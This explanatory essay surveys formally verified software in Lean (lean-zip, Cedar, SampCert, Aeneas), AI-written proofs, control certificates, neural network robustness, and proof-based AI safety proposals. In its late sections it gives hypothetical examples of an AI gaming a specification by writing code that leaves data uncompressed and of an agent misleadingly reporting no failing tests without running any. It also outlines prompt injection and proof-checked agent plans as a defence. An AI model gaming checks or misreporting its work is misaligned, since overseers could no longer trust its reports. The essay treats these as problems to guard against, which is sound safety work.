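Adam Langley, a software engineer, wrote a decoder for a newer format, Zstandard. He explains in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) that the decoder relies on a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol and determines how many bits to read next. The format's official description gives three sample tables for testing, but language models used Lean to prove facts about every table the program could build. One of these facts is that, for each symbol in use and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to that target. A fast decoder depends on such facts,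 which in most languages appear only in comments, if at all.

Several models could do these proofs in about 20 minutes on a $20-a-month subscription. They had to change some of Langley's code to make it easier to reason about. His decoder is also ten times slower than the standard one, though he wrote it as an exercise. He tried to avoid this kind of slowness by proving that optimized machine code matched Lean functions, but this worked only for tiny functions.

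### Two bugs in lean-zip

In April 2026 a programmer tested lean-zip after Claude had proved its main theorem, and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The programmer had a Claude agent fuzz the program, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. The theorems and documentation were deleted first so that the agent would not give up because the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 hostile files based on past weaknesses in zlib.

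It found two faults, one of them in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. Nobody had written a specification for this part of the program or proved anything about it.

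The other fault was in Lean's C++ runtime, which manages memory. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Computers store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For the largest possible n, the calculation went wrong:

```
n = 2^64 − 1
24 + n = 2^64 + 23, stored as 23
```

The runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then let the program read a whole file into that space and overwrite the memory after it. Attackers often use such overflows to take control of a program. This one affected every version of Lean 4, and a five-line Lean program unrelated to compression could trigger it. The release notes from Lean (2026) list a fix in version 4.29.1, on April 14.

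Neither fault contradicts the theorem. Lean's logic treats a byte array as a mathematical object and does not model how a computer reserves memory for it, so proving more about lean-zip would not have revealed the overflow. That would require verifying the runtime itself. The archive bug was easier to prevent, since a specification could require the program to reject sizes larger than the file.

The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code itself. The post treats this as the remarkable result and compares it with an earlier study of CompCert, the verified C compiler, which found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations. But the proofs only partly explain the absence of memory errors, because Lean checks array accesses and manages memory automatically. Most Lean programs would avoid these errors even if nothing had been proved about them.

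When someone calls a program verified, it is worth asking what theorem was proved, which files it covers, and which code people are trusting without proof.

### Cedar and SampCert

Cedar is a language in which developers write rules about who may do what in an application. One rule might allow people to edit lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar's authorizer allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Amazon built the production version in Rust, a language popular for writing fast, secure software.

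According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), the team did not write Cedar's production version in Lean because few programmers know the language, it lacks many useful libraries, and debugging would have required expertise in both Lean and the C code it generates. They also decided against proving theorems about the Rust code directly, because the tools of the time could not handle much of Rust's standard library.

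They wrote a readable model in Lean that is 1,673 lines long, compared with 15,693 for the production code, and added 5,714 lines of proofs. The proofs show, for example, that a request is denied if no rule permits it and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The hardest proof was about the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. It shows that if the validator accepts a rule, running that rule will never cause a type error, such as comparing two users with "less than".

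These are theorems about the Lean model. Amazon uses differential testing to compare the production code with the model. A program generates millions of random rules and requests, feeds them to both, and reports any disagreement. The tests run for six hours a day on each part of the system.

Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while attempting proofs, including one that could make the validator run forever. They found 21 more by testing. Eight of those 21 were in the code that reads and formats rules, which had no Lean model, so the proofs did not cover it.

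A bug in the Rust code can survive if the random inputs never trigger it. Suppose it affects one in 10 million generated inputs and the tests try 10 million a day. The tests would miss it on 37% of days, but the chance of missing it for a week would be about 0.1%. A bug triggered only by inputs that the generator never produces is a greater danger, because the tests will miss it however long they run.

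*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extends Cedar's proofs beyond what they covered in 2024, to programs that analyze sets of rules, for example to determine whether the rules deny every possible request. Such a program translates the question into a formula and gives it to an SMT solver, which searches automatically for values that make the formula true. Torlak proved that the translation is correct and that any example the solver finds can be turned back into a real request, but the proofs assume that the solver itself is correct. With the paper's framework, modeling and verifying five analyses took one working day.

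SampCert, Jean-Baptiste Tristan's library for differential privacy, depends on much deeper mathematics. Differential privacy lets organizations publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual, by adding random noise to the results. Small errors in how a computer generates the noise can destroy the protection. SampCert has over 12,000 lines of Lean proofs, which use Fourier analysis and the Poisson summation formula from Mathlib to show that its programs draw noise from the right distributions.

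Amazon uses SampCert in a service that lets companies analyze data together. According to a Lean talk, one of SampCert's samplers is more than twice as fast as the one in diffprivlib, a standard library. A custom program extracts the code that Amazon runs, so users have to trust that program instead of Lean's compiler.

| | Proved in Lean | Tested or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | Decompression recovers the original data | Compatibility with zlib is tested; Lean's compiler and runtime are trusted |
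| Cedar | Properties of a Lean model and of rule analyses | The match between model and Rust code is tested; the SMT solver is trusted |
| SampCert | The samplers produce the right distributions | The code extractor is trusted |

### Translating Rust with Aeneas

Aeneas, which Breitner used for the con-ron kernel, translates Rust code into Lean, so people can prove theorems about production code instead of a separate model. It depends on Rust's rule that only one part of a program may change a piece of data at a time. No other part can see the data halfway through a change, so Aeneas can represent the change as a function from the old value to the new one. Here is a small Rust program that adds 1 to a number in place:

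```rust
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x = *x + 1; }
```

The translation looks roughly like this:

```lean
def add_one (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1#u32
```

The type `Result` allows for failure because a 32-bit number cannot exceed 4,294,967,295. A specification would be that if x is below this limit, the program succeeds and returns x + 1. Someone who modeled x as a natural number would not have noticed the need for this precondition.

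Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, which it is rewriting in Rust. Engineers write ordinary Rust and keep optimizing it for particular processors, while others adapt the proofs. Son Ho says in Lean's talk, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." That is encouraging, but Ho works on the project and the talk gives no figures.

The Ethereum Foundation has hired help with zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce short proofs that a computation was done correctly. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes using Aeneas and a similar tool, hax, to translate these machines' cryptographic libraries. A bug in one step of such a library could invalidate every proof the machine produces.

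Aeneas handles only safe Rust. Programmers can mark code as unsafe to switch off some of the compiler's checks, and according to Lean's talk, about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software come from such code. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool for verifying unsafe code. Developers write Lean specifications in the comments of their code, and when Lean cannot inspect an unsafe operation, they can state what it does as an axiom. If an axiom is wrong, the kernel will still accept proofs that rely on it.

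Translation also adds to the trusted computing base. Someone who relies on a theorem about Rust code has to trust that Aeneas translated the code correctly and that the Rust compiler compiled it correctly.

### How Lean compares with other tools

Computer scientists were verifying important software with other proof assistants long before Lean. By 2009, verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). Cedar has 3.4 lines of Lean proof for each line of its model, but comparing the two ratios would unfairly favor Lean, because the seL4 proof covers the C code itself rather than a model of it.

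| System | Who or what finds the proofs | Software record |
|---|---|---|
| Isabelle | People, with strong automation | seL4 |
| Rocq | People, with tactics | The CompCert compiler |
| Dafny | Mostly an SMT solver | Cedar's first model |
| Verus | Mostly an SMT solver, on annotated Rust code | High-performance systems at Microsoft |
| Lean | People and AI, with tactics | Cedar, SampCert, SymCrypt |

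Dafny and Verus were built for programmers. Users write a specification next to their code, and an SMT solver tries to prove automatically that the code meets it. Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust* emphasizes that Verus users write their specifications and proofs in Rust, so they don't need another language. But solvers can be unpredictable. Langley recalls that in F*, a similar language, it was easy to write something that kept the solver running for hours. De Moura, who also created the SMT solver Z3, adds that small changes to a program can break a working proof. A solver that returns only pass or fail also gives an AI system little guidance on what to try next.

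*Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) builds the same small data structure, a bitset, in both languages. A bitset represents a set of numbers by switching on one bit for each number in the set. For numbers from 0 to 127, it needs two 64-bit words. A domain of size d needs d/64 words, rounded up, which a Lean programmer can write as `(d + 63) / 64`.

In Rust, adding 63 to a very large d would overflow, so Verus rejects this formula and Crichton had to write a longer one. He also had to tell the solver how to use a statement that begins with "for all". The proof was easier in Lean because natural numbers have no upper limit and the bitset's type already records how many words it has. But this Lean version stores each word separately, which takes more memory than Rust's compact array. Part of Lean's advantage therefore came from describing a program that matches the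 hardware less closely.

Program verification in Lean is becoming more automatic. Velvet, a tool built in Lean, lets people verify programs in the style of Dafny. It was about three times slower than Dafny, but after an intern at the Lean FRO moved it to SymM, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. These results are preliminary and come from Lean's developers. If they are confirmed, users could have Dafny's convenience while a small kernel checks the result, whereas Dafny's users must trust the solver and the software around it.

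### CSLib and what carries over from mathematics

The parts of Lean that don't depend on the subject carry over well from mathematics to software. The kernel checks a theorem about a program exactly as it checks one about prime numbers. Lean's *Test "cedar"*, a page on the Lean Kernel Arena, shows several independent kernels accepting all of Cedar's proofs, which fill 15.9 million lines when exported. General-purpose AI models are also used in both fields. The Claude models behind lean-zip had no special training for proofs, and people use the same models for mathematics.

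Mathlib is useful for verifying some software. SampCert needed Fourier analysis, and cryptography uses a lot of algebra and number theory. But verifying a file parser does not require schemes or p-adic numbers, and Mathlib contains little about network protocols, memory or operating systems. Cedar's team had to write even its own basic sets and maps, with 681 lines of proofs, because Lean's standard ones did not work inside a recursive definition of Cedar's values.

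CSLib aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. According to Lean's talk, it is meant as a foundation for teaching, research and new verification work, including work by AI. Three of the six members of its steering committee work at least partly for Amazon and two for Google DeepMind, whereas most of Mathlib's maintainers are academics. Companies have a reason to build CSLib because they will use it on their own products, but they may put less effort into parts of computer science that don't help them.

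CSLib's contributors will also find it harder to agree on definitions. Mathematicians had settled what a prime number is long before anyone wrote it in Lean. A programmer who writes "number" may mean a natural number, a 32-bit integer that overflows or a decimal approximation, and each is right for some programs. CSLib can still provide shared definitions of standard algorithms, programming languages and models of computation, but the specification of a particular product has to come from the product's owner and changes whenever the product does. Extending SymCert's proofs to cover three new Cedar features took Torlak four to eight days per feature.

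Mathlib's review habits are worth copying for software specifications, where reviewers look for missing conditions and awkward definitions. These habits matter less for proofs that no other project will reuse. A company may not care whether a proof is elegant if AI can quickly rebuild it when it breaks.

### How well AI writes verified code

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Max Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes the specification and AI writes both the program and the proof. Several benchmarks from 2025 test AI on this task or harder versions of it.

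The VERINA benchmark has 189 programming tasks in Lean and grades code, specification and proof separately. When it came out, the best general-purpose models wrote correct code for well over half of the tasks but produced valid proofs for fewer than 5% in one attempt. CLEVER has 161 problems and is stricter about specifications. The model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden one, so it is hard to succeed with one that is too weak. Early systems solved almost none of the problems from start to finish.

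A larger vericoding benchmark, also from 2025, gives models the specifications. Models solved 27% of its Lean problems, 44% of its Verus problems and 82% of its Dafny problems. The problems differ across the three languages, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that an SMT solver saves a model a lot of routine work.

Those scores are too old to describe current models. Langley's proofs took 20 minutes in July 2026, and lean-zip's main theorem was finished nine days after the project began. Ilya Sergey verified the rules that Move, a language for financial contracts, uses to control access to data. With Claude's help, he produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, and he estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI. Claude did most of the routine proofs, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies, and one difficult part took two days.

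These examples probably make AI look somewhat better than it is, because people are more likely to write about experiments that worked. They also have unusually clear specifications. Compression formats have public standards, and it is easy to say what a decompressor should return. Langley is not sure the same approach will work on larger systems, where changing one precise type can force changes throughout the program and the proofs may become too hard even for good models.

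### De Moura's case for a verified software stack

De Moura wants to use proofs to rebuild the most important layers of modern software: cryptography, core libraries, databases, network protocols and compilers. He argues that AI writes code faster than people can review it, and that accidental bugs and deliberate sabotage will get past testing. Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used security library, survived two years of human review. A specification is independent of whoever wrote the code, so it protects users even if the author is an untrustworthy AI system.

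Verification is usually considered too expensive. De Moura thinks AI will remove most of this expense and leave people to concentrate on specifications. To make those easier to write, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, an ordinary ten-line sorting program could specify one that runs on hundreds of processors. AI would write the fast version and prove that the two always give the same result.

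This method works well when only the result matters. But two programs that return the same result can still differ in time and memory use, and in what they reveal to an attacker. De Moura gives the example of a cryptographic program whose running time depends on a secret key. He is right that a proof of constant running time would catch the leak, but someone must think to ask for that proof and must model the processor's timing in Lean.

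He also writes that a proof "cannot be gamed". That holds for a fixed specification and a sound kernel, but an AI system that can influence the specification can still game it. For instance, it could specify a compression library only by the theorem that decompression recovers the data, then write code that leaves the data uncompressed. People would need to write or at least review specifications separately from the code.

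De Moura's most ambitious claim is that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the whole is correct by construction. In regulator's forum thread on *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a commenter calls this a mistake. For example, two programs might each meet the specification "if you receive a message, reply to it", but when connected to each other, both may wait forever for the first message. Both proofs would still be correct, because the specification doesn't require either program to send the first message. De Moura's claim is true only if the shared specification includes everything the components assume about each other, and writing such a specification is much of the work for large systems.

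A library with a narrow guarantee is still safer than one with none, and others can extend its proofs later. The most demanding public test of a verified stack so far is Signal Shot, a joint project of the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO. They want to use Aeneas, Mathlib, CSLib and AI to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. They will have to specify how two phones, a server and an attacker can interact, which is much harder than specifying what a decompressor should return.

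## What is missing for specifying physical systems and AI behaviour

Engineers who verify a program can reason about the code that will run. For a physical system, they must first write a mathematical model, and no proof assistant can check that the model matches the system. A neural network is also code, but its behavior depends on learned numbers that nobody chose individually. Conduct such as honesty is even harder to specify, because people haven't agreed on what the specification should contain.

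### A barrier certificate for a warm room

Suppose a room is x degrees from its target temperature, and the heating and cooling system corrects the error in proportion to its size. A simple model is the differential equation x′ = −x, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. If the room starts within one degree of the target, it should never be more than two degrees off.

Engineers can prove this with a barrier certificate. This is a function B of the system's state that is at most 0 wherever the system can start, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases while the system runs. Here B(x) = x² − 1 works:

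```
Start:   |x| ≤ 1  →  B(x) = x² − 1 ≤ 0
Unsafe:  |x| > 2  →  B(x) > 3
Motion:  B′ = 2x · x′ = 2x · (−x) = −2x² ≤ 0
```

B starts at 0 or below and never increases, so the room cannot reach a state where B is above 3. (The same argument shows that |x| never exceeds 1.) The method is attractive because it does not require solving the equation, and most equations in engineering have no solution that anyone can write down.

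In Lean, the claim looks like this:

```lean
theorem room_is_safe (x : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hx : ∀ t, HasDerivAt x (-x t) t) (h0 : |x 0| ≤ 1) :
    ∀ t ≥ 0, |x t| ≤ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `hx` is the differential equation x′(t) = −x(t) for every time t. Mathlib has what is needed to replace the `sorry`, namely the rules for derivatives and the theorem that a function cannot increase if its derivative is never positive.

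Many controllers act at fixed intervals, which makes the mathematics easier. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) consider a system whose next state is always *a* times its current one. They prove in Lean that if |*a*| ≤ 1, a system that starts between −*r* and *r* stays there. The proof is a short induction that uses no theory of differential equations. Reading the room's temperature once per unit of time gives such a system, with *a* = 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

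### What Mathlib has on differential equations

The basic result for equations in continuous time is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. If the right-hand side is smooth enough, exactly one solution passes through each starting point. *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean* (Yin and Kudryashov, 2026) describes about 2,500 lines of Lean on this theorem and its consequences. Parts of this code are now in Mathlib.

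But the theorem guarantees a solution only for a short time, and a safety claim usually covers all future time. This can make a Lean statement misleading. For example, the equation x′ = x², starting from x = 1, has the solution 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at time 1/2 and goes to infinity at time 1. If someone copied the theorem above and changed only the equation, the new theorem would concern functions that satisfy x′ = x² at every time. No such function starts at 1, so Lean would accept a proof that every solution starting at 1 stays below 2.

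To exclude such cases, a user has to prove that solutions exist for all time. The standard argument is that a solution can end only by growing without bound, so one that stays in a bounded region continues forever. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) reports that Mathlib had no general theorem of this kind as of July 2026. Yin and Kudryashov prove that solutions exist for all time on compact spaces such as a sphere, but the temperature of a room is a point on a line, which isn't compact. For x′ = −x the user doesn't need such a theorem, because they can write down the solution, x(0)e⁻ᵗ, and check it.

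Peano's and Carathéodory's existence theorems are also missing. Peano's theorem covers equations whose right-hand side is continuous but not smooth enough for Picard–Lindelöf, such as x′ = √x starting from 0, which has more than one solution. Lean's *Peano existence theorem for ODEs* notes that Mathlib already has the key ingredient of the proof. Carathéodory's theorem allows inputs that jump, as when a thermostat switches a heater on.

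Doll and Shames built a separate control theory library on top of Mathlib. It includes Lyapunov's theorem, which uses a function similar to a barrier certificate to show that a system that starts near its resting point stays near it. Their version covers both resting points and sets, for systems that move continuously, in steps or in a mixture of the two. They also prove the small-gain theorem, which concerns two components connected in a loop. If one amplifies signals by a factor of at most γ₁ and the other by at most γ₂, and γ₁γ₂ < 1, disturbances entering the loop cannot grow without limit. One of their examples is x′ = −rx, a slightly more general form of the room equation.

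Isabelle has a longer record in this field. Yin and Kudryashov cite Isabelle proofs about numerical methods for approximating solutions, but their own Lean code does no computation.

A system is globally asymptotically stable if it settles to its resting point from any start and stays close when it begins close. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide this for every system whose equations are polynomials with all terms of the same degree, which is a fairly simple class. The main results have a Lean proof. More library work will therefore not give engineers a program that settles every case, though they can still prove that particular systems are stable.

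### Certificates that AI finds

For a complicated system, the hard part is finding the function B. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the certificate. A program turns the proposal into a list of conditions and sends most of them to SMT solvers, the automatic search tools that Dafny and Verus rely on. If a solver finds a counterexample, the model must propose another certificate. If the solvers run out of time on a condition, a second agent tries to prove it in Lean.

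One of the paper's examples has two variables and a controller that the model must also design. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disk of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the circle of radius 1 around the origin as the barrier. The solvers quickly confirmed three of the four conditions. The last condition, that the system always moves inward on this circle, has a formula containing a cosine. Two of the solvers can't handle cosines, a third needs limits on the variables, and the fourth timed out after 30 seconds. In Lean, the agent proved the condition on its third attempt, using the fact that 1 + cos x is never negative.

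The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one try and no feedback. Solvers alone could not have confirmed 22 of the 81 certificates. These are good results because the field has mostly tested its tools on systems with few variables, and 25 of these problems have five or more. The guarantee is weaker than that of a full Lean proof, though, because users have to trust the solvers for every condition the solvers confirmed.

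### The equation and the device

These proofs are all about equations, but the real room has windows and people in it, and its thermometer may be wrong. A better model adds a disturbance d, so that x′ = −x + d. As long as d stays between −2 and 2, x cannot rise above two degrees, because at x = 2 the correction is at least as strong as the disturbance. But a constant disturbance of 3, perhaps from an open window in winter, pushes x toward 3. Lean can prove each of these statements, but somebody has to measure how large d gets.

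A delay is worse because nothing in the original equation indicates it. If the controller acts on readings that are two time units old, the equation becomes x′(t) = −x(t − 2). The controller now keeps heating after the room is warm, and the temperature swings grow without limit. The proof for x′ = −x is still correct, but that equation no longer describes the room.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) distinguishes whether a proof is valid from whether its definitions capture the intended physics and whether that physics fits the system in question. Lean checks only the proof. Physicists can test the definitions much as Mathlib's contributors do, by proving known special cases, symmetries and limits, but they need experiments to test whether the physics fits the system.

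### Physlib, formerly PhysLean

The main physics library in Lean began as HepLean, became PhysLean, and is now Physlib. In *PhysLean moving again*, Tooby-Smith (2026) announced in February that the library would merge with one on quantum information, to keep the field from splitting into many small projects. Physlib community (2024) lists seven maintainers, a quarter as many as Mathlib has. *Lean4Physics* (2025) describes a different library for college-level problems, also called PhysLib, and gives it to language models along with a system of units.

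Physlib covers some electromagnetism, quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. Its contributors start from the assumptions a physicist would use, rather than trying to derive everything from one set of axioms. They state these assumptions as hypotheses of the theorem, which is safer than adding them with Lean's `axiom` command because two physical theories may contradict each other. AI-assisted work that hasn't been fully reviewed goes into a separate layer, PhyslibAlpha.

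Formalization has already caught a mistake in physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), Tooby-Smith examines a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. The question is whether the energy V of two fields has a lower limit. For fields pointing in a direction k, with overall size K, the energy is

```
V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)
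```

If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value of V in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). The energy therefore has a lower limit only if a single bound on J₂²/J₄ holds for all such directions. The 2006 paper claimed that its condition was equivalent to having a lower limit, but Tooby-Smith found a potential that meets the condition and has no lower limit.

Tooby-Smith chose the paper because it looked easy and likely to be right, and believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper. The mistake affects only borderline cases and probably has few consequences. Lean can find mathematical mistakes like this one, but it cannot check whether real Higgs fields follow the model.

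### Noise and rounding

Engineers often describe disturbances as random. Mejari and colleagues represent a random signal in Lean as a function of time and chance, using Mathlib's probability theory. They used it to check a lemma from a standard textbook about recovering a noise signal e from a filtered version v. The lemma appears to hold for every possible signal. But suppose the filter subtracts half the previous value from the current one, and e happens to halve at every step:

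```
e(t) = 1/2ᵗ
v(t) = e(t) − e(t−1)/2 = 1/2ᵗ − 1/2ᵗ = 0
```

The filtered signal is always 0, so nobody can recover e from it. Random noise has probability 0 of producing such a signal, so the lemma holds with probability 1. Mejari and colleagues proved this corrected version. The proof needs Mathlib's theorems on exchanging infinite sums and expectations.

That example uses discrete time. Modelling noise that acts continuously requires Brownian motion, the standard model of a randomly jittering path. Rémy Degenne and colleagues constructed it in Lean in 2025, in a project built on Mathlib. Proving that a system with continuous noise is safe with 99.9% probability would also require stochastic calculus, the theory of differential equations driven by such paths.

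Controllers also round numbers, because computers store most fractions in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. A theorem about Mathlib's real numbers may therefore not hold for the program that runs on the device.

Lean has floating-point numbers, but its kernel cannot reason about them because the processor carries out their operations and Lean's logic does not define them. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of the 32-bit format inside Lean's logic, bit by bit, including infinities and the special value for undefined results. It proves that the basic operations give the correctly rounded result as long as nothing overflows. Rocq has had a library for proofs about floating-point arithmetic, Flocq, since 2011.

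The bit-by-bit version is very slow. In one experiment with a small neural controller, a training step took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's exact arithmetic, around 80,000 times as long.

### The robustness of a neural network

A neural network that recognizes handwritten digits should not change its answer because a few pixels got slightly darker. Local robustness makes this precise. Every input within ε of x must get the same label as x:

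```lean
def LocallyRobust {n m : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → ℝ) → Fin m)
    (x : Fin n → ℝ) (ε : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ y, (∀ i, |y i - x i| ≤ ε) → f y = f x
```

Here `f` is the network, which takes n pixel values and returns one of m labels. The definition needs only ordinary Mathlib. Describing a particular `f` takes more work, because it requires a definition of each kind of layer and a copy of every weight (the learned numbers) as data that Lean can read. Each 32-bit weight is an exact fraction, so copying it loses no precision.

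For a network with one layer, proving robustness takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a network has two inputs and chooses label A over B when 3x₁ − 2x₂ is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.4), this score is 0.7. If each input can change by at most 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so it stays positive and the label is robust. If each input can change by 0.2, the score can fall to −0.3, which would flip the label.

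Deeper networks need a method for carrying such bounds through many layers. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each number in the network, but the resulting bounds can be far too wide. For example, if two numbers are both equal to x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0. The method uses only their separate ranges, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Better methods, such as CROWN, track how each number depends on the input.

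TorchLean, the best-developed Lean work of this kind, defines networks in a style familiar to users of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. The same definition is used to run a network, train it and prove things about it. This matters because engineers usually convert a trained network to another format before verifying it, and a mistake in the conversion means the proof is about a different network. George and colleagues also prove that TorchLean's method for computing derivatives, which training depends on, is correct for the operations it supports.

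The networks with verified results are tiny. One is a single-layer classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and about 650 weights. It labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and a Lean program certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each pixel value. On 30 problems about larger networks for handwritten digits, TorchLean's simplest method proved none and CROWN proved 6. An outside tool found bounds for 13, but those count only if Lean can check them.

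Even the 6 proofs are weaker than they sound, because the Lean program that checked them used built-in floating-point numbers to save time. The proofs therefore depend on a correct program and processor as well as on the kernel. Floating-point errors are a danger here. George and colleagues cite 2020 research that exploited rounding errors to find inputs that fooled networks a verifier had declared robust.

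TorchLean has definitions for parts of language models too, including attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words. These definitions can expose bugs, such as a model that uses later words when predicting earlier ones. Other Lean projects cover narrower topics. Cipollina and colleagues (2025), for instance, formalized Hopfield networks, an early model of memory. None of this is close to a robustness proof for a language model with billions of weights, and it isn't obvious what such a proof should establish. Two sentences can differ by one word and mean opposite things, so "within ε" has no useful counterpart for text.

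Robustness is also a weak property. A network that labels every image "7" is perfectly robust. A slight rotation that a person would hardly notice may fall outside the definition, because it can change some pixels by much more than ε. The definition is exact because it replaces "a change that doesn't matter" with a distance that a computer can measure.

### Trying to define honesty and harm

It is harder to find a measurable replacement for honesty. One might require an AI system to assert only true sentences. This is too strict, since an honest person can be mistaken, and it needs a formal definition of truth for every English sentence. A better attempt compares what the system asserts with what it believes:

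```lean
def Honest {Sentence : Type} (Asserts Believes : Sentence → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, Asserts s → Believes s
```

Lean accepts this definition, but the user still has to supply `Asserts` and `Believes`. Someone who supplies the same thing for both can prove that any system is honest:

```lean
theorem anyone_is_honest {Sentence : Type} (A : Sentence → Prop) :
    Honest A A := fun _ h => h
```

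To prevent this, somebody has to define a model's beliefs in terms of things Lean can represent, such as the numbers the network computes while producing its answer. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that predicts from these numbers whether the model treats a sentence as true. A theorem could then show that the model's assertions agree with the probe. Whether the probe detects belief is an empirical question, like the accuracy of the thermometer.

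The definition also allows a system to mislead people with true statements. An agent that ran no tests can report that it found no failing tests. Ruling this out requires a model of what the listener will conclude, which varies from one listener to another.

Defining harm raises similar problems. A natural definition is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose an AI assistant notices that two of a user's medicines are dangerous together and doesn't mention it. The user is no worse off than they would be without an assistant, but much worse off than if the assistant had spoken up, so whether the assistant harmed them under this definition depends on which comparison is used.

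Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Almost every action has some tiny chance of hurting somebody, and so does doing nothing, so a rule against all risk would forbid almost everything. Once people have made these choices, they can write them in Lean, but they would also need a model of the world good enough to work out what would have happened otherwise. Building that is a much bigger task than modeling a room.

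### Rules on what an agent may do

Rules about an agent's actions are far easier to state, as Cedar's authorization rules show. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments, but only to approved recipients and only up to $100 in total:

```lean
structure Payment where
  recipient : String
  cents : ℕ

def Permitted (approved : List String) (log : List Payment) : Prop :=
  (∀ p ∈ log, p.recipient ∈ approved) ∧
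    (log.map (·.cents)).sum ≤ 10000
```

Every term here has an exact meaning, and a program can check the rule before each payment. The author still has to write the rule carefully, because if the $100 limit applied to each payment instead of to the total, an agent could pay the same recipient a hundred times.

In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*, Meijer proposes that agents submit a whole plan together with a proof that it follows the rules. A separate system would check the proof before carrying out the plan. This is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. The attacker may persuade the agent to write a plan that breaks the rules, but the agent couldn't prove that the plan follows them.

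Many organizations write their rules in ordinary language. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* describes an Amazon service that translates documents such as a staff handbook or a city's zoning laws into formal rules. Users refine the rules by trying them on test cases, and the service then checks an AI agent's answers against them. A rule that employees must give 30 days' notice translates well, but "reasonable" notice is ambiguous, so somebody has to pick a number.

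Narrow rules still allow a lot of bad conduct. The payment rule, for example, doesn't stop an agent from lying to an approved recipient about what the money is for. It also works only if the agent has no other way to pay, which is a claim about the whole computer system rather than the log.

### Could proofs keep powerful AI safe?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want to go much further than rules for payments. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that proofs are the only way to guarantee control of AI that is more capable than people. Since checking a proof is easy, people could let a powerful AI system search for proofs without trusting it. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. Since nobody can verify a huge neural network directly, they suggest using AI to extract what the network has learned into ordinary code,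 and verifying the code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general scheme. It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In the heated room example, the world model is x′ = −x + d with d between −2 and 2, the specification is that |x| never exceeds 2, and the verifier is Lean. For less predictable systems, the proof might only put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

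*Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (Miyazono, 2025) makes a more practical case, mostly about cybersecurity. It argues that formal verification has been rare because few people can do it, and that AI may soon make up for the shortage. The software projects of 2026 suggest this was a good prediction.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof guarantees something about symbols, not about the physical world. Strong guarantees about the world would require accurate models and detailed measurements of its current state, and neither exists for the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases. Dickson doubts that AI will supply them soon, because people lack information about the world rather than mathematics. A proof also can't show that a physical device matches the one it describes, so somebody has to inspect the device.

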